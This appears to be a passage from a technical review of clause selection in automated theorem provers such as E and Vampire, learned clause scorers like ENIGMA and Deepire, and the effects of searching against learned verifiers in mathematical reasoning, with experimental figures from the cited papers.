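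Goal direction, which means preferring clauses related to the conjecture, had mixed results in 2016. Alone, it solved 4,998 problems, fewer than plain symbol counting. Combined with age at 5 to 1, it solved 7,379, slightly more than symbol counting at the same ratio. A decade later, Schulz got a much larger gain by adapting an idea from another prover, Twee. In this method, E gives every variable-free term in the conjecture a short name, so that clauses containing those terms count as short.

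The even-number example shows why this helps. The conjecture contains f(f(a)), so E adds the definitions f(a) = c₁ and f(c₁) = c₂. After selecting these definitions, E shortens P(f(a)) to P(c₁) and P(f(f(a))) to P(c₂), which have two symbols each. P(g(a)) still has three, so selection by symbol count now leads directly to the proof.

On 19,351 problems, with a 60-second limit on computing time, the 10-to-1 mix solved 8,600 without these names and 9,386 with them. When Schulz left such terms unchanged and only counted each as one symbol in the score, it solved 9,010. The names therefore do more than reorder the queue, and Schulz found cases where inferences with the new definitions produced useful clauses. The four strategies in his initial comparison solved 9,804 different problems between them.

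### How few selected clauses a proof uses

Schulz and Möhrmann also measured how good the individual choices were. Their given-clause utilisation ratio is the share of selected clauses that appear in the finished proof, so a perfect heuristic has a ratio of 1. In the refutation of the even-number problem, the prover selected six clauses and used five, a ratio of 0.83. In the longer version, it selected 1,023 clauses by weight and used 10, a ratio of about 0.01, but it still found the proof.

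They compared four heuristics on about 2,000 non-trivial problems that all four could solve. Heuristics with higher ratios solved more problems overall, but the ratios were low even on these fairly easy problems, and lower still on harder ones. If anything, the ratios overstate how well the heuristics perform, because they leave out problems on which the search failed.

One cause is that a clause score rates individual clauses, while the prover needs good inferences. Two promising clauses can combine into a useless one. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) points out that the properties of a clause are only vaguely related to the inferences it makes possible.

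A prover can therefore find thousands of proofs using a score that is wrong about most of the clauses it ranks highly. For the same reason, finding more proofs with the help of a learned verifier does not show that the verifier can identify which proofs are correct.

### Layered clause selection

Developers often know something about a problem that neither age nor weight captures. When a problem involves arithmetic, for example, Vampire adds general axioms about numbers. It then combines these axioms into many short clauses, most of them irrelevant, and selection by weight keeps choosing them. *Layered Clause Selection for Theory Reasoning* (Gleiss and Suda, 2020) addressed this by measuring how much of each clause's derivation consists of such axioms.

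Suppose that a clause's derivation uses n axioms, t of which are general axioms of this kind, and that these make up at most an eighth of the axioms in useful proofs. The clause's score is max(8t − n, 0), the number of other axioms its derivation would need to add to bring the share down to an eighth. With t = 3 and n = 5, the score is 19.

Layered clause selection uses this score to sort clauses into groups. Each group has its own age and weight queues, and a second ratio sets how often the prover picks from each group. In the most successful version, 84 of every 97 picks came from clauses with a score of 16 or less.

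An earlier design had separated "good" clauses from "bad" ones. Gleiss and Suda instead used overlapping groups, the last of which contains every waiting clause. The prover selects a clause with a bad score only when it is that group's turn and the clause is the best in the group by age or weight. This overlap made it much easier to find a ratio that worked, and it kept age and weight as a fallback if the new score was misleading.

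With a ten-second limit, Vampire's default strategy solved 886 of 20,795 problems, and the layered version solved 1,176, a third more. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because Gleiss and Suda had removed many problems that were easy for the default strategy and reported the best settings from a partly random search. The gain was smaller when they added the layers to Vampire's competition portfolio, the set of strategies it tries one after another. The portfolio then solved 5,629 problems, up from 5,479, with 344 gained and 194 lost.

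A companion paper, *Layered Clause Selection for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* (Gleiss and Suda, 2020), tested four features on 18,294 TPTP problems. Grouping clauses by how closely their ancestors are related to the conjecture raised the number solved from 9,108 to 9,525. Using all four features solved only one more problem, and the best combination solved 9,601. Repeated runs of the same strategy could differ by about a dozen problems, so small differences mean little. On 103 software verification problems, a single default configuration solved 18 and a portfolio of layered configurations solved 78. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts.

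### Giving up completeness for speed

Because completeness sets no time limit, developers have also built strategies that knowingly rule out some proofs in order to reach others sooner.

One way is to restrict which parts of a clause take part in inferences. A clause such as "not A or B" has two parts, or literals, and using both makes the waiting set grow faster. Provers therefore select some of the literals and ignore the rest. The standard proof of completeness requires them to select either a literal with a "not" or all the literals that rank highest in a fixed ordering. Reger, Suda and colleagues (2016), in *Selecting the Selection?*, show what can go wrong without this condition, using four clauses that cannot all be true. The contradiction is out of reach if the prover selects these literals:

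| Clause | Selected literal |
|---|---|
| A or B | B |
| A or not B | A |
| not A or B | not A |
| not A or not B | not B |

Only two inferences are possible. The first and last clauses give "A or not A", and the middle two give "B or not B". Both conclusions are always true and therefore useless, so the search ends without finding the contradiction.

Reger and colleagues nevertheless found that breaking the condition usually helped. Their best method, lookahead selection, estimates how many new clauses each literal would produce and selects the literal with the lowest estimate. In ten-second runs on 11,107 problems, the version that respected the condition proved 4,333, while the incomplete version that ignored it proved 4,718, including 156 that no other tested strategy proved. In the incomplete version's successful runs, only about 3% of selections broke the condition.

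Complete strategies are still useful, because a portfolio without them would lose many proofs. In a separate collection of 786,000 proofs, which took over 160 years of processor time to gather, 824 problems had been solved only with complete selection and 229 only with incomplete selection. This doesn't show that a typical complete method is better, since Vampire has more complete selection methods than incomplete ones.

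Another way to save time is to discard axioms before the search begins. Hoder and Voronkov (2011), in *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning*, discuss problems from the CYC knowledge base that come with over three million axioms but have proofs that need fewer than 20. Their method, SInE, starts from the symbols in the conjecture and adds axioms whose rarest symbol is one of these. The symbols in the added axioms can then bring in more axioms in the same way. The idea is that a rare symbol is usually specific, so an axiom in which it is the rarest symbol probably helps to define it.

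In one of Hoder and Voronkov's examples, the conjecture is that beer is a liquid. The axioms include "beer is a beverage" and "beverages are liquids", along with facts about petrol, stone, Guinness and pilsner. "Beer" occurs in three axioms and "beverage" in only two, so "beverage" is the rarest symbol in both of the axioms that the proof needs. Since "beverage" doesn't occur in the conjecture, SInE leaves out both axioms and the conjecture can't be proved. Deleting the irrelevant axiom about pilsner makes "beer" as rare as "beverage", and SInE then selects both axioms. Hoder and Voronkov added a tolerance setting that also fixes the example by letting slightly more common symbols bring in axioms.

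Despite this fragility, SInE won the large-theory division at the 2008 world championship for theorem provers, and the winners in the next two years used the same method. Sutcliffe's *SRASS* system chose axioms by their meaning instead of by symbol frequency, and it also solved many problems that the underlying prover could not solve alone.

Restrictions like these can fail on very simple problems. Reger and Suda's *Set of Support for Theory Reasoning* gives the example (x × (1 + y)) + z = x + ((x × y) + z). A short proof first combines two arithmetic axioms to get x × (1 + y) = x + (x × y). When Reger and Suda prohibited inferences between such axioms, Vampire could not solve the problem even in competition mode.

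### Whether provers trade away soundness

All of these strategies preserve soundness. Literal selection reduces the number of inferences, but each remaining inference is valid. A proof from 20 axioms is also a proof from the three million axioms that include them. Vampire also tracks whether its strategy is incomplete, and if so, it returns "Unknown" when it runs out of clauses.

A portfolio of incomplete strategies misses only the proofs that every member misses, so adding strategies can make it more complete. Errors from unsound strategies accumulate, however, because the portfolio accepts every falsehood that any member accepts. If even one false clause contradicts the axioms, the prover can derive the empty clause whatever the conjecture is, and so "prove" anything.

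These experiments do not test soundness, however, because they measure success by the number of problems solved. Schulz and Möhrmann used only problems they assumed were provable. A broken prover that printed "proved" for every input would have scored 13,774 out of 13,774, beating the evolved heuristic by 5,351. Schulz's newer test set includes problems with no proof, which such a prover would get wrong, but his tables list only successes. Detecting a false acceptance requires comparing each answer with the problem's known status or checking the proof, which most major provers can now print.

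## Experiments with learned scores inside formally checked provers

Hand-built scores are wrong about most of the clauses they rank highly, so scores learned from data could do much better. Because even a poor score can't make a sound prover accept a false theorem, researchers have been able for a decade to put flawed neural networks into working provers and measure how much the provers improve.

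### How a clause scorer learns from proofs

Training starts from proofs the prover has already found. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, as used in ENIGMA, a family of learned guidance systems for the prover E. Once E has found a proof, each clause it selected counts as a positive example if the proof uses it and a negative example otherwise. Clauses that E derived but never selected get no label, which cuts the data from millions of clauses to thousands. A model learns to predict the labels, E searches again with the model's guidance, and the new proofs are added to the training data for the next round. The ENIGMA researchers ran this loop for several months and trained on more than three million proofs.

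In the six-round refutation of the even-number problem, this recipe gives five positive examples and one negative example, which is the rule about adding ten. The fact P(g(a)) gets no label because the prover never selected it.

Suda also learns from the clauses left waiting. At each selection, a waiting clause with score l gets the probability eˡ divided by the sum of eˡ over all waiting clauses. Training raises the probabilities of the clauses that ended up in the proof. After round 4 of the refutation, P(f(a)) and P(g(a)) are waiting. If their scores are equal, each has a probability of 1/2, and the penalty for P(f(a)) is −log(1/2), or 0.69. If training raises the score of P(f(a)) until it is 2 higher than the other, its probability rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, which suits a prover that uses them only to choose the next clause.

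Real training data are very lopsided. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, which introduced the guidance system Deepire for Vampire, started from 734 successful searches in which Vampire had selected 3.9 million clauses and used 30,000 of them in proofs. A model that classified every clause as useless would be right more than 99% of the time but give the prover no guidance. Deepire's training therefore gives the used and unused clauses of each search equal total weight.

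### What the labels leave out

A negative label means only that one proof did not use the clause. Suppose the even-number problem had a fifth clause, "not P(g(x)) or P(f(f(x)))", meaning that x + 4 is even whenever x + 10 is. The prover could then derive P(f(f(a))) from P(g(a)) as quickly as from P(f(a)). If it used P(f(a)), Suda's training would lower the score of P(g(a)), and the next version of the prover would be less likely to find the proof that uses P(g(a)). Nothing in the training loop corrects this as long as the first proof keeps working.

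On that problem the bias is harmless, since one proof is enough. It can hurt on a new problem that can only be proved by the neglected route. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) gives an example in which Vampire proved the same problem with each of two models trained on different problem sets, selecting 389 clauses with the first and 338 with the second. Each proof contained a different clause of 51 symbols. The second model gave the long clause in its own proof a score of about −23 and the one in the other proof about −50, although both were useful. We can't tell from one case how many proofs are lost to the bias, and differences in the training problems may explain part of the gap in scores.

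Collecting several proofs of each problem reduces the bias. If a clause is positive in one proof and negative in another, the model learns something closer to how often the clause helps. But the loop left the ENIGMA researchers with hundreds of different proofs for some problems and only one for others. To keep easy problems from dominating, they limited the number of proofs per problem in some rounds, for example to six random ones, or to the shortest, the longest and one of medium length.

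Failed searches are a bigger gap, because they contain no proof of the conjecture and so supply no positive examples. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) describes this as a blind spot. If a problem set jumps from easy problems to very hard ones, the prover soon finds no new proofs to learn from and gets stuck. The paper's remedy is to treat a statement the prover did derive as if it had been the goal. A search that failed to prove its conjecture but derived P(g(g(a))), which says that 20 is even, contains a complete proof of that statement, and that proof can supply positive examples.

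*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same idea to a system that invents its own conjectures, and extracts hundreds of new true statements from each search. In its experiments, relabelling was crucial for moving on to harder statements that the system could still prove. The relabelled statements are theorems because the system derived them by valid steps, though many may be of little interest.

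A failed search can also supply negative examples once another search has solved the same problem. Deepire's second round of training drew on 1,528 solved problems, about half of which only the guided prover had solved. The guided searches contained few of the unguided prover's typical mistakes, so a model trained on them had little chance to learn to avoid those mistakes. Adding the unguided prover's failed runs on these problems raised the number solved from 1,268 to 1,394.

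### Why early networks were too slow

Stephan Schulz, who wrote the prover E, was already using past proofs to learn clause selection in the 1990s. *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use deep neural networks for this task. The networks were trained on proofs of theorems from the library of the proof assistant Mizar. Given the negated conjecture and a waiting clause, they estimated the probability that the proof would use the clause. On a test set with equal numbers of used and unused clauses, the best networks classified about four in five correctly.

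The networks slowed the search. In the time a network took to score one clause on an ordinary processor, E could perform hundreds or thousands of inferences, so a guided search often processed only 1% as many clauses as an unguided one. On 25,361 theorems that no automated prover had yet proved, E's own heuristic found 458 proofs after a filter had picked out promising axioms. When E alternated between that heuristic and a network, it found only 383.

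Loos and colleagues improved E's results by using the network only at the start of the search. E alternated between the network and its own heuristic for 20 minutes, then used its own heuristic alone for 10 minutes. They intended the slow first phase to pick out the essential clauses and the fast second phase to finish the proof. With two versions of the axiom filter, E proved 1,101 of the theorems this way, compared with 674 using only its own heuristic.

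The most accurate network classified 81.5% of the test clauses correctly and led to 997 proofs, while a simpler and faster network with 80.3% accuracy led to 1,101. A wrong score wastes one of the prover's selections, so a small gain in accuracy helps little if each score takes much longer to compute.

### ENIGMA's fast models

ENIGMA took the opposite approach. Blaauwbroek and colleagues recount that it began with simple features of a clause, such as short paths through its syntax tree, and a very fast linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. In *ENIGMA-NG*, Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues (2019) then replaced the linear classifier with boosted decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions about the features) and neural networks. They presented the results as the first practically convincing use of such models for guiding provers of this kind.

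In *ENIGMA Anonymous*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020) give the clearest comparison of fast and slow models. They trained decision trees and a graph neural network, which represents clauses and symbols as linked nodes and passes information along the links. Both kinds of model ignored symbol names so that what they learned could apply to problems with different vocabulary. E then ran on 57,880 Mizar problems, choosing roughly half its clauses with the model and half with its usual heuristic. One set of runs was limited to ten seconds per problem, and another to 5,000 generated clauses per problem, regardless of time.

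| Model | Solved in 10 seconds | Solved within 5,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,966 | 10,679 |
| Decision trees, round 1 | 20,679 | 17,917 |
| Graph network, round 1 | 20,912 | 19,755 |
| Decision trees, round 2 | 23,280 | 20,760 |
| Graph network, round 2 | 23,156 | 21,737 |
| Decision trees, round 3 | 24,347 | 22,661 |
| Graph network, round 3 | 23,262 | 22,169 |

In the first round, the graph network solved 1,838 more problems than the trees under the clause limit, but only 233 more under the time limit because it was slower. By the third round, the trees solved more problems under both limits, so speed during the search can't fully explain their lead.

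Blaauwbroek and colleagues also suggest that a faster but slightly weaker learner can overtake a stronger one, because it completes more searches in the same time and so produces more training data. That is plausible in general but doesn't explain this table, because the graph network had 50 million training examples in the third round and the trees had 47 million. Training time may matter more here. The third-round trees took 40 minutes to train and the network took more than a day, so the researchers could try many more settings for the trees.

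The graph network also scored better on a classification test. In the third round it recognised 91% of the useful clauses, compared with 81% for the trees, and the two were almost equal on useless clauses. However, each model was tested on clauses from the problems it had newly solved, which weakens the comparison.

Later versions of ENIGMA used both kinds of model. The trees first discarded the clauses that looked clearly useless, and a graph network running on graphics processors scored the rest. Another model predicted whether two clauses were worth combining. If it predicted with high confidence that they weren't, E put the resulting clause into a "freezer" and took it out only if it ran out of other clauses. Because the model could be wrong, deleting these clauses would have made the prover incomplete.

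The strongest version, which used graphics processors, proved 60% of the Mizar problems within two minutes each, given the library facts that the human proofs used. E's standard automatic mode proved 38% with the same time limit but without graphics processors. An earlier version of the learned prover had proved that for every natural number there is a larger prime. The search took six seconds and 734 rounds of the given-clause loop. The proof has 83 steps and uses the number n! + 1, which the prover had to construct from the facts supplied.

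### Why provers kept the old heuristic

Most of these systems still made many of their choices by age and symbol count. The Deepire experiments show what happened without them. Deepire's first model knew nothing about a clause except how the prover had derived it, down to which built-in axioms about arithmetic and other theories it came from. Vampire used the model in several ways on 20,795 problems, with ten seconds for each:

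| How Vampire used the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 756 |
| Highest model score first | 55 |
| Clauses the model called useful first, oldest first among them | 190 |
| Mostly the old heuristic, with some picks from the previous queue | 686 |
| The old heuristic, applied in turn to all clauses and to those called useful | 1,036 |

The same model performed very badly in the second row but produced a 37% gain in the last. The last row uses the best method, Gleiss and Suda's layered clause selection, which keeps the tuned mixture of age and symbol count even among the clauses that the model scores well. In the second row, nothing stops the prover from selecting ever larger clauses with good scores. Large clauses also slow the rest of the prover's work, because checking whether one clause makes another redundant takes longer. Blaauwbroek and colleagues likewise say that mixing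 in clause length limits the damage when a model wrongly gives a large clause a good score.

Vampire needed this protection because the model often made mistakes. The model recognised 86% of useful clauses, so if a proof needs ten and the errors are independent, it would recognise all ten only 22% of the time. In the test data, it rejected at least one clause of the known proof for most problems. Vampire could still reach such a clause through the picks that ignored the model.

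Lowering the model's threshold for classifying a clause as useful also helped, raising the number of problems solved from 1,036 to 1,066. When a score guides a search, accepting a useless clause wastes a little time, but rejecting a clause may remove the one that the proof needs. A verifier that decides which proofs to accept needs a high threshold instead.

The mixed approach also lets the prover delay scoring a clause until it reaches the front of the old heuristic's queue, which most clauses never do. Delaying the scoring and storing scores for clauses with the same derivation history cut the share of time that Vampire spent on the model from 73% to 33%. Without these two changes, the best method solved only 782 problems, barely more than the prover without a model.

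### Vampire with a single learned queue

By 2023 there was an exception to the rule that mixing works best. Blaauwbroek and colleagues report that iProver, which uses a different method, did better with a graph network alone than with a mixture. They partly credit better training data, taken from many moments during a search instead of only from its end.

Suda used the same kind of data for the version of Vampire that selects clauses from a single learned queue. This version can use a powerful graph network because it runs the network only once per problem, before the search begins. The graph network produces a list of numbers for each symbol and each starting clause. Two much smaller networks then score each new clause by combining the numbers for its symbols and for the clauses it came from. They act as learned versions of symbol count and age.

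Suda trained the system on 15,000 problems from the TPTP library and tested it on the other 4,477. With about ten seconds per problem, the guided prover solved 20% more of the test problems than Vampire's default strategy. Loading and running the network counted toward the limit and used about 39% of the allowed processor instructions in unsuccessful searches. Better selections made up for this extra computation. On the test problems that both versions solved, the guided version needed on average 5.5 times fewer selections, and it needed more in only 7% of cases.

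The gain doesn't depend on copying the old heuristic. In one experiment, the first round of proofs came from a network with random weights, which could solve only the easiest problems. After training, the prover still outperformed the default strategy, but it did worse than the version that had started from the default strategy's proofs. The best version used proofs gathered from repeated runs and was also meant to give more weight to problems the prover had only recently learned to solve. Chvalovský and colleagues later discovered that a bug had kept this weighting from affecting the training, so the improvement must have come from the other changes.

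In a separate experiment, Suda trained on the whole library for 12 days with about 39 seconds per problem. Over 30 rounds, the prover solved 130 problems with a rating of 1.0, which means no known system could solve them when the library's maintainers last rated its problems. For 49 of these problems, there was no record of any system ever having solved them. The default strategy solved only two problems with this rating, each in one run out of five.

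The prover had no proofs of these 130 problems to copy, even though the problems were in its training set, which would normally be a reason for doubt. It learned only from proofs it had found itself, so it had to prove each of these problems using what it had learned from others.

### Four problem sets and a failure to transfer

Success on TPTP, a varied collection, might suggest that the network had learned something general about finding proofs. Chvalovský and colleagues tested this on three more sets of problems, exported from the libraries of the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. They trained a separate model on each set, with about 12 seconds per problem and 25 rounds of proving and training.

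| Problem set | Default strategy | With its own model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP, training problems | 8,511 of 15,500 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar, unseen problems | 1,543 of 5,000 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle, unseen problems | 2,178 of 5,000 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq, unseen problems | 399 of 5,000 | 772 | 93.5% |

Every model helped on its own problem set. The Coq experiment had the strictest test, because the unseen problems came from separate software packages whose definitions and lemmas were not in the model's training data. The gain on the Coq training problems was much larger, at 248%, so much of what that model learned seems to have been specific to the packages it trained on.

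As each model improved on its own problem set, it got worse on the other three, until Vampire solved fewer of those problems with it than with the default strategy, which uses no model. The only exception was the TPTP model, which beat the default on the Mizar problems. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems that came from Mizar. When Chvalovský and colleagues trained a new model without them, it also soon fell below the default.

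The researchers also examined individual searches. On one TPTP problem, the TPTP model led Vampire to a proof in roughly 160 selections, and no clause of the proof ranked below about 50th in the waiting set. They had the Coq model score the same clauses without influencing the search. It ranked the last of the proof's clauses about 8,000th, whereas the TPTP model had ranked it first.

The researchers guess that the models mainly learn to cope with how each library encodes its problems, and learn much less about how to run a prover in general. Proof assistants have types, such as "natural number" or "set", which an export to first-order logic has to express somehow. The Mizar export adds conditions of the form "if x is a natural number", while the Isabelle export wraps terms in markers that name their types. These choices matter little to a mathematician, but they change the structure of the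 clauses, and a network that ignores symbol names can use only that structure.

An earlier ENIGMA result fits this guess. On 13,370 theorems from a newer version of the Mizar library, more than half of which involved new terminology, E still proved 58% more theorems with the model than in its standard mode. The new theorems used the same encoding as the training data, but they came from the same library too, so a shared style of mathematics could also explain the success.

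Two other observations suggest that encoding explains only part of the poor transfer. The Mizar model failed on one Mizar problem that came with many irrelevant facts, while its training problems had included only the facts that the human proof needed. Ordinary prover settings also transferred badly. Chvalovský and colleagues tuned a strategy for each problem set by trying Vampire's options, without any neural network. The strategies tuned on TPTP and Mizar beat the default on both of those sets but did worse than it on the Isabelle and Coq problems. The sets may need different kinds of search. The researchers studied single problems closely but have not yet found one dominant cause.

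Their remedy was to train one model on all four sets together, which took 17 days. The joint model was no larger than the models trained on single sets, but it reached 95% to 101% of each one's performance on its own set. This solves the practical problem for anyone who knows in advance where the problems will come from. It doesn't show that the joint model learned general principles because, as the researchers point out, the network may recognise which set a problem belongs to and score its clauses accordingly. Testing the model on a fifth library would give better evidence of whether it learned general principles.

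A learned verifier for prose proofs could fail in the same way, by relying on features of the writing that happened to accompany correct proofs in its training data. This failure would be harder to detect, because Vampire solves measurably fewer problems when it uses the wrong model, while a verifier still returns a grade when it misjudges an unfamiliar kind of proof.

### What guidance adds to a portfolio

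A gain over one strategy can overstate the benefit to users, because provers usually run a portfolio of strategies that make up for one another's weaknesses. Chvalovský and colleagues trained models for five complementary strategies on TPTP. With its model, each strategy solved 24% more problems on average, but the five together solved only 13.9% more. One reason is that some of the strategies differed in their clause selection settings, which have no effect when a model guides the strategy.

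The team then spent 20 days on an automatic search for new strategies, once without models and once with them. The search without models produced 569 strategies, which together solved 12,720 problems. The search with models needed only 244 strategies to solve 13,195. All the strategies together solved 13,247, 4.1% more than the unguided ones alone. Given enough time and enough different strategies, the unguided prover had solved most of the problems that the guided one solved.

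The models helped more under a short time limit. The researchers arranged the strategies into schedules, which run one strategy after another for set amounts of time. At about ten seconds per problem, the best schedule combining guided and unguided strategies solved 76.1% of the library, compared with 67.8% for the best unguided schedule, a relative gain of 12.2%. Mathematicians who call a prover from inside a proof assistant usually wait only a few seconds, so the result for the short limit is probably the more useful one. However, the team scored both schedules on the same problems it used to build them, so both would probably do somewhat worse on new problems.

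Guidance can also make up for a worse set of inference rules. Vampire solved 55.3% of TPTP with its default strategy, but only 40.4% without the ordering restrictions that normally limit its inferences. A trained model raised the unrestricted result to 61.3%, even though it had to choose from a much more crowded waiting set. A model for the default strategy reached 70.3%.

### Value functions in language-model provers

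Provers built on language models make similar choices but take larger steps. In Lean, a proof state is a list of goals still to prove, and a tactic is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with others. The language model, or generator, proposes several tactics, and Lean runs them and rejects any that fail. The search then chooses which resulting state to work on next. Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

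Ranking these states takes the least computation when the search uses the generator's own probabilities. It multiplies the probabilities of the tactics that led to each state and works next on the state with the highest product. This favours short proofs. A state reached by ten tactics with a probability of 0.5 each has a product of about 0.001, so it ranks below a state reached by a single tactic with a probability of 0.01. Ranking by the average log probability per step reverses the order, because the long path scores −0.69 and the short one −4.6.

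A value function estimates whether the search can finish from its current state, regardless of the path that led there. It can help when a tactic to which the generator assigns high probability leads to a dead end. To prove "A or B", for example, it is enough to prove A, and Lean accepts a tactic that makes A the new goal. If A is false, that goal is impossible to prove. A good value function would rank that state low.

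The main systems differ in whether they use a learned value function. OpenAI's GPT-f, built in 2020 for the proof assistant Metamath, first ranked its goals by the generator's probabilities. OpenAI then trained a value function on the system's own proof attempts and reported that this improved the prover. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also learned a value function along with the generator. BFS-Prover, which ByteDance released in 2025, had no value function and ranked states by the generator's probabilities, adjusted for length. It still did better on a standard set of competition problems than earlier tree-search provers that had a value function.

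BFS-Prover shows that a strong prover can do without a value function, but not that adding one would be useless, because the competing systems also differed in their generators, training data and number of attempts. To isolate the value function's contribution, an experiment would have to keep the generator and computing budget the same and change only the score. The budget matters because scoring a state takes time that the system could spend proposing more tactics, as Loos and colleagues found with clauses. Suda's 20% gain meets this standard for clause selection, since both versions of Vampire had the same limit on processor instructions, including those used by the network.

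The gain may be smaller when the generator is strong. A generator that has learned from many successful proofs already gives low probabilities to many tactics that lead nowhere, so its probabilities contain part of what a value function would learn. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* relies on a similar connection when it measures how hard a statement is by the probability that its generator assigns to the finished proof. Training a value function on past searches also has the same label bias as training a clause scorer, because a provable goal can count as a failure if the search ran out of time. Many newer provers have no partial proofs to rank, because they write a whole proof at once and try again if Lean rejects it.

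## Experiments that optimise against learned verifiers

Provers can rely on fixed inference rules or a kernel when a score is wrong. When language models write ordinary mathematical solutions, a learned verifier's score is often the only check. A system can optimise for that score by searching for solutions that score well, or by training a model to write them. Over-optimisation occurs when the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers measure it by recording true quality separately, for example with an answer key not used in the optimisation.

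### Search that discards every good path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares repeated sampling with search guided by a learned verifier. In repeated sampling, a language model writes several complete solutions independently. In guided search, it writes eight possible next steps for each partial solution. The verifier scores all the results, and the search keeps the highest-scoring eighth, repeating the process until the solutions are complete.

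Yu and colleagues used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each with about seven billion parameters, and trained an outcome value model and a process reward model for each. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They used the verifier only to guide the search, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution matched the answer key.

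With one finished solution per problem, guided search was ahead. With 32, it was behind on both problem sets, with both generators and both kinds of verifier. The table gives its lead over plain sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points of problems solved:

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
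|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, none in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions mostly grows with difficulty, and grows further when the training data contain no problems at the level tested. People most want a better search for these hard and unfamiliar problems. The comparison also favours guided search because it counts only finished solutions. Guided search wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so it used roughly eight times as much computation for the same number of solutions.

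Verifier-guided search can solve more problems than independent sampling when each produces one solution, but fewer when each produces 32. Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. One attempt then solves 10% of the problems, and 32 attempts solve 97%. Suppose also that guided search fails only when the verifier leads it to discard every good path, and that this happens on a quarter of the problems however many paths the search keeps. Guided search then solves 75% of the problems whether it produces one finished solution or 32.

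Yu and colleagues found that searches failed mainly because they discarded good paths. They examined searches that used the outcome value model and kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. To test whether a partial solution could still succeed, they had the generator complete it several times and checked whether any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, at least one candidate at some step could still succeed, but the search discarded every such candidate. In the other failures, the generator produced no candidate that could succeed at some step. The test is imperfect because a completion can reach the right answer by luck, but the gap between the two causes is large.

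A prover that gives a useful clause a bad score usually keeps the clause in its waiting set, where an age queue will eventually reach it. This kind of search has no waiting set. One of the two remedies that Yu and colleagues tried partly compensates by choosing survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. On the two sets with unfamiliar difficulty levels, random choice increased how often the eight survivors included a good path, when one was available, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

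The weakest preference for high scores they tried still gained 11 points on both of those sets. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as estimated probabilities should, that setting makes the best candidate at most 1.1 times as likely to be selected as the worst. Choosing almost at random therefore worked better than taking the eight highest scores. The eight highest-scoring paths can be similar and share a mistake, which random choice tends to avoid. Yu and colleagues measured single selections, but not how many more problems a whole search would solve.

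### Why longer solutions are riskier

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a lower bound on how often such a search goes wrong. A partial solution is called viable if some continuation reaches the right answer. In the paper's model, the verifier's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

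Suppose that one step offers v viable candidates and d dead ends, and that the search keeps only the top scorer. Leave out the random errors, and let γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end, measured in units of σ. Now pick any number a. If the random error of every viable candidate is below a, and that of at least one dead end is above a + γ (also in units of σ), a dead end must have the top score. The search therefore chooses a dead end with probability at least

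Φ(a)ᵛ × (1 − Φ(a + γ)ᵈ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This holds for every a, so one can use the a that gives the largest value.

When the only viable candidate leads by two standard deviations, the search goes wrong at least 12% of the time against seven dead ends and at least 39% of the time against 63. Mistakes also accumulate, because the search can't return to a path it has deleted. If every step has a 12% risk of error, a ten-step solution fails at least 72% of the time.

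As with whole proofs, generating more candidates can hurt as well as help. When the generator is weak, most of the extra candidates are dead ends. Keeping w candidates instead of one reduces the risk of discarding every viable candidate, since w dead ends must then outscore them all, but doesn't eliminate it.

The theorem assumes that the random errors are independent. In practice, a verifier that overrates one partial solution probably overrates similar ones too. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, therefore favours variety. It chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

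total score − B × √(sum of similarities),

where the sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Two identical solutions have a sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B, while two unrelated ones have a sum of 2 and a penalty of about 1.4B. Suppose B is 0.3, two near-copies score 0.9 each, and an unrelated solution scores 0.8. The two copies are worth 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and one copy with the unrelated solution is worth 1.7 − 0.42 = 1.28, so the search keeps the mixed pair.

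The penalty equals the largest total error the set can have, assuming that similar solutions have similar errors and that B limits the size of those errors. The true size is unknown, so the method estimates B from how much the verifier's scores vary within a solution, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. They report an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search. This figure gives a lot of weight to small changes on two sets of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the larger GSM8K and MATH-500 sets, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points and averaged about two.

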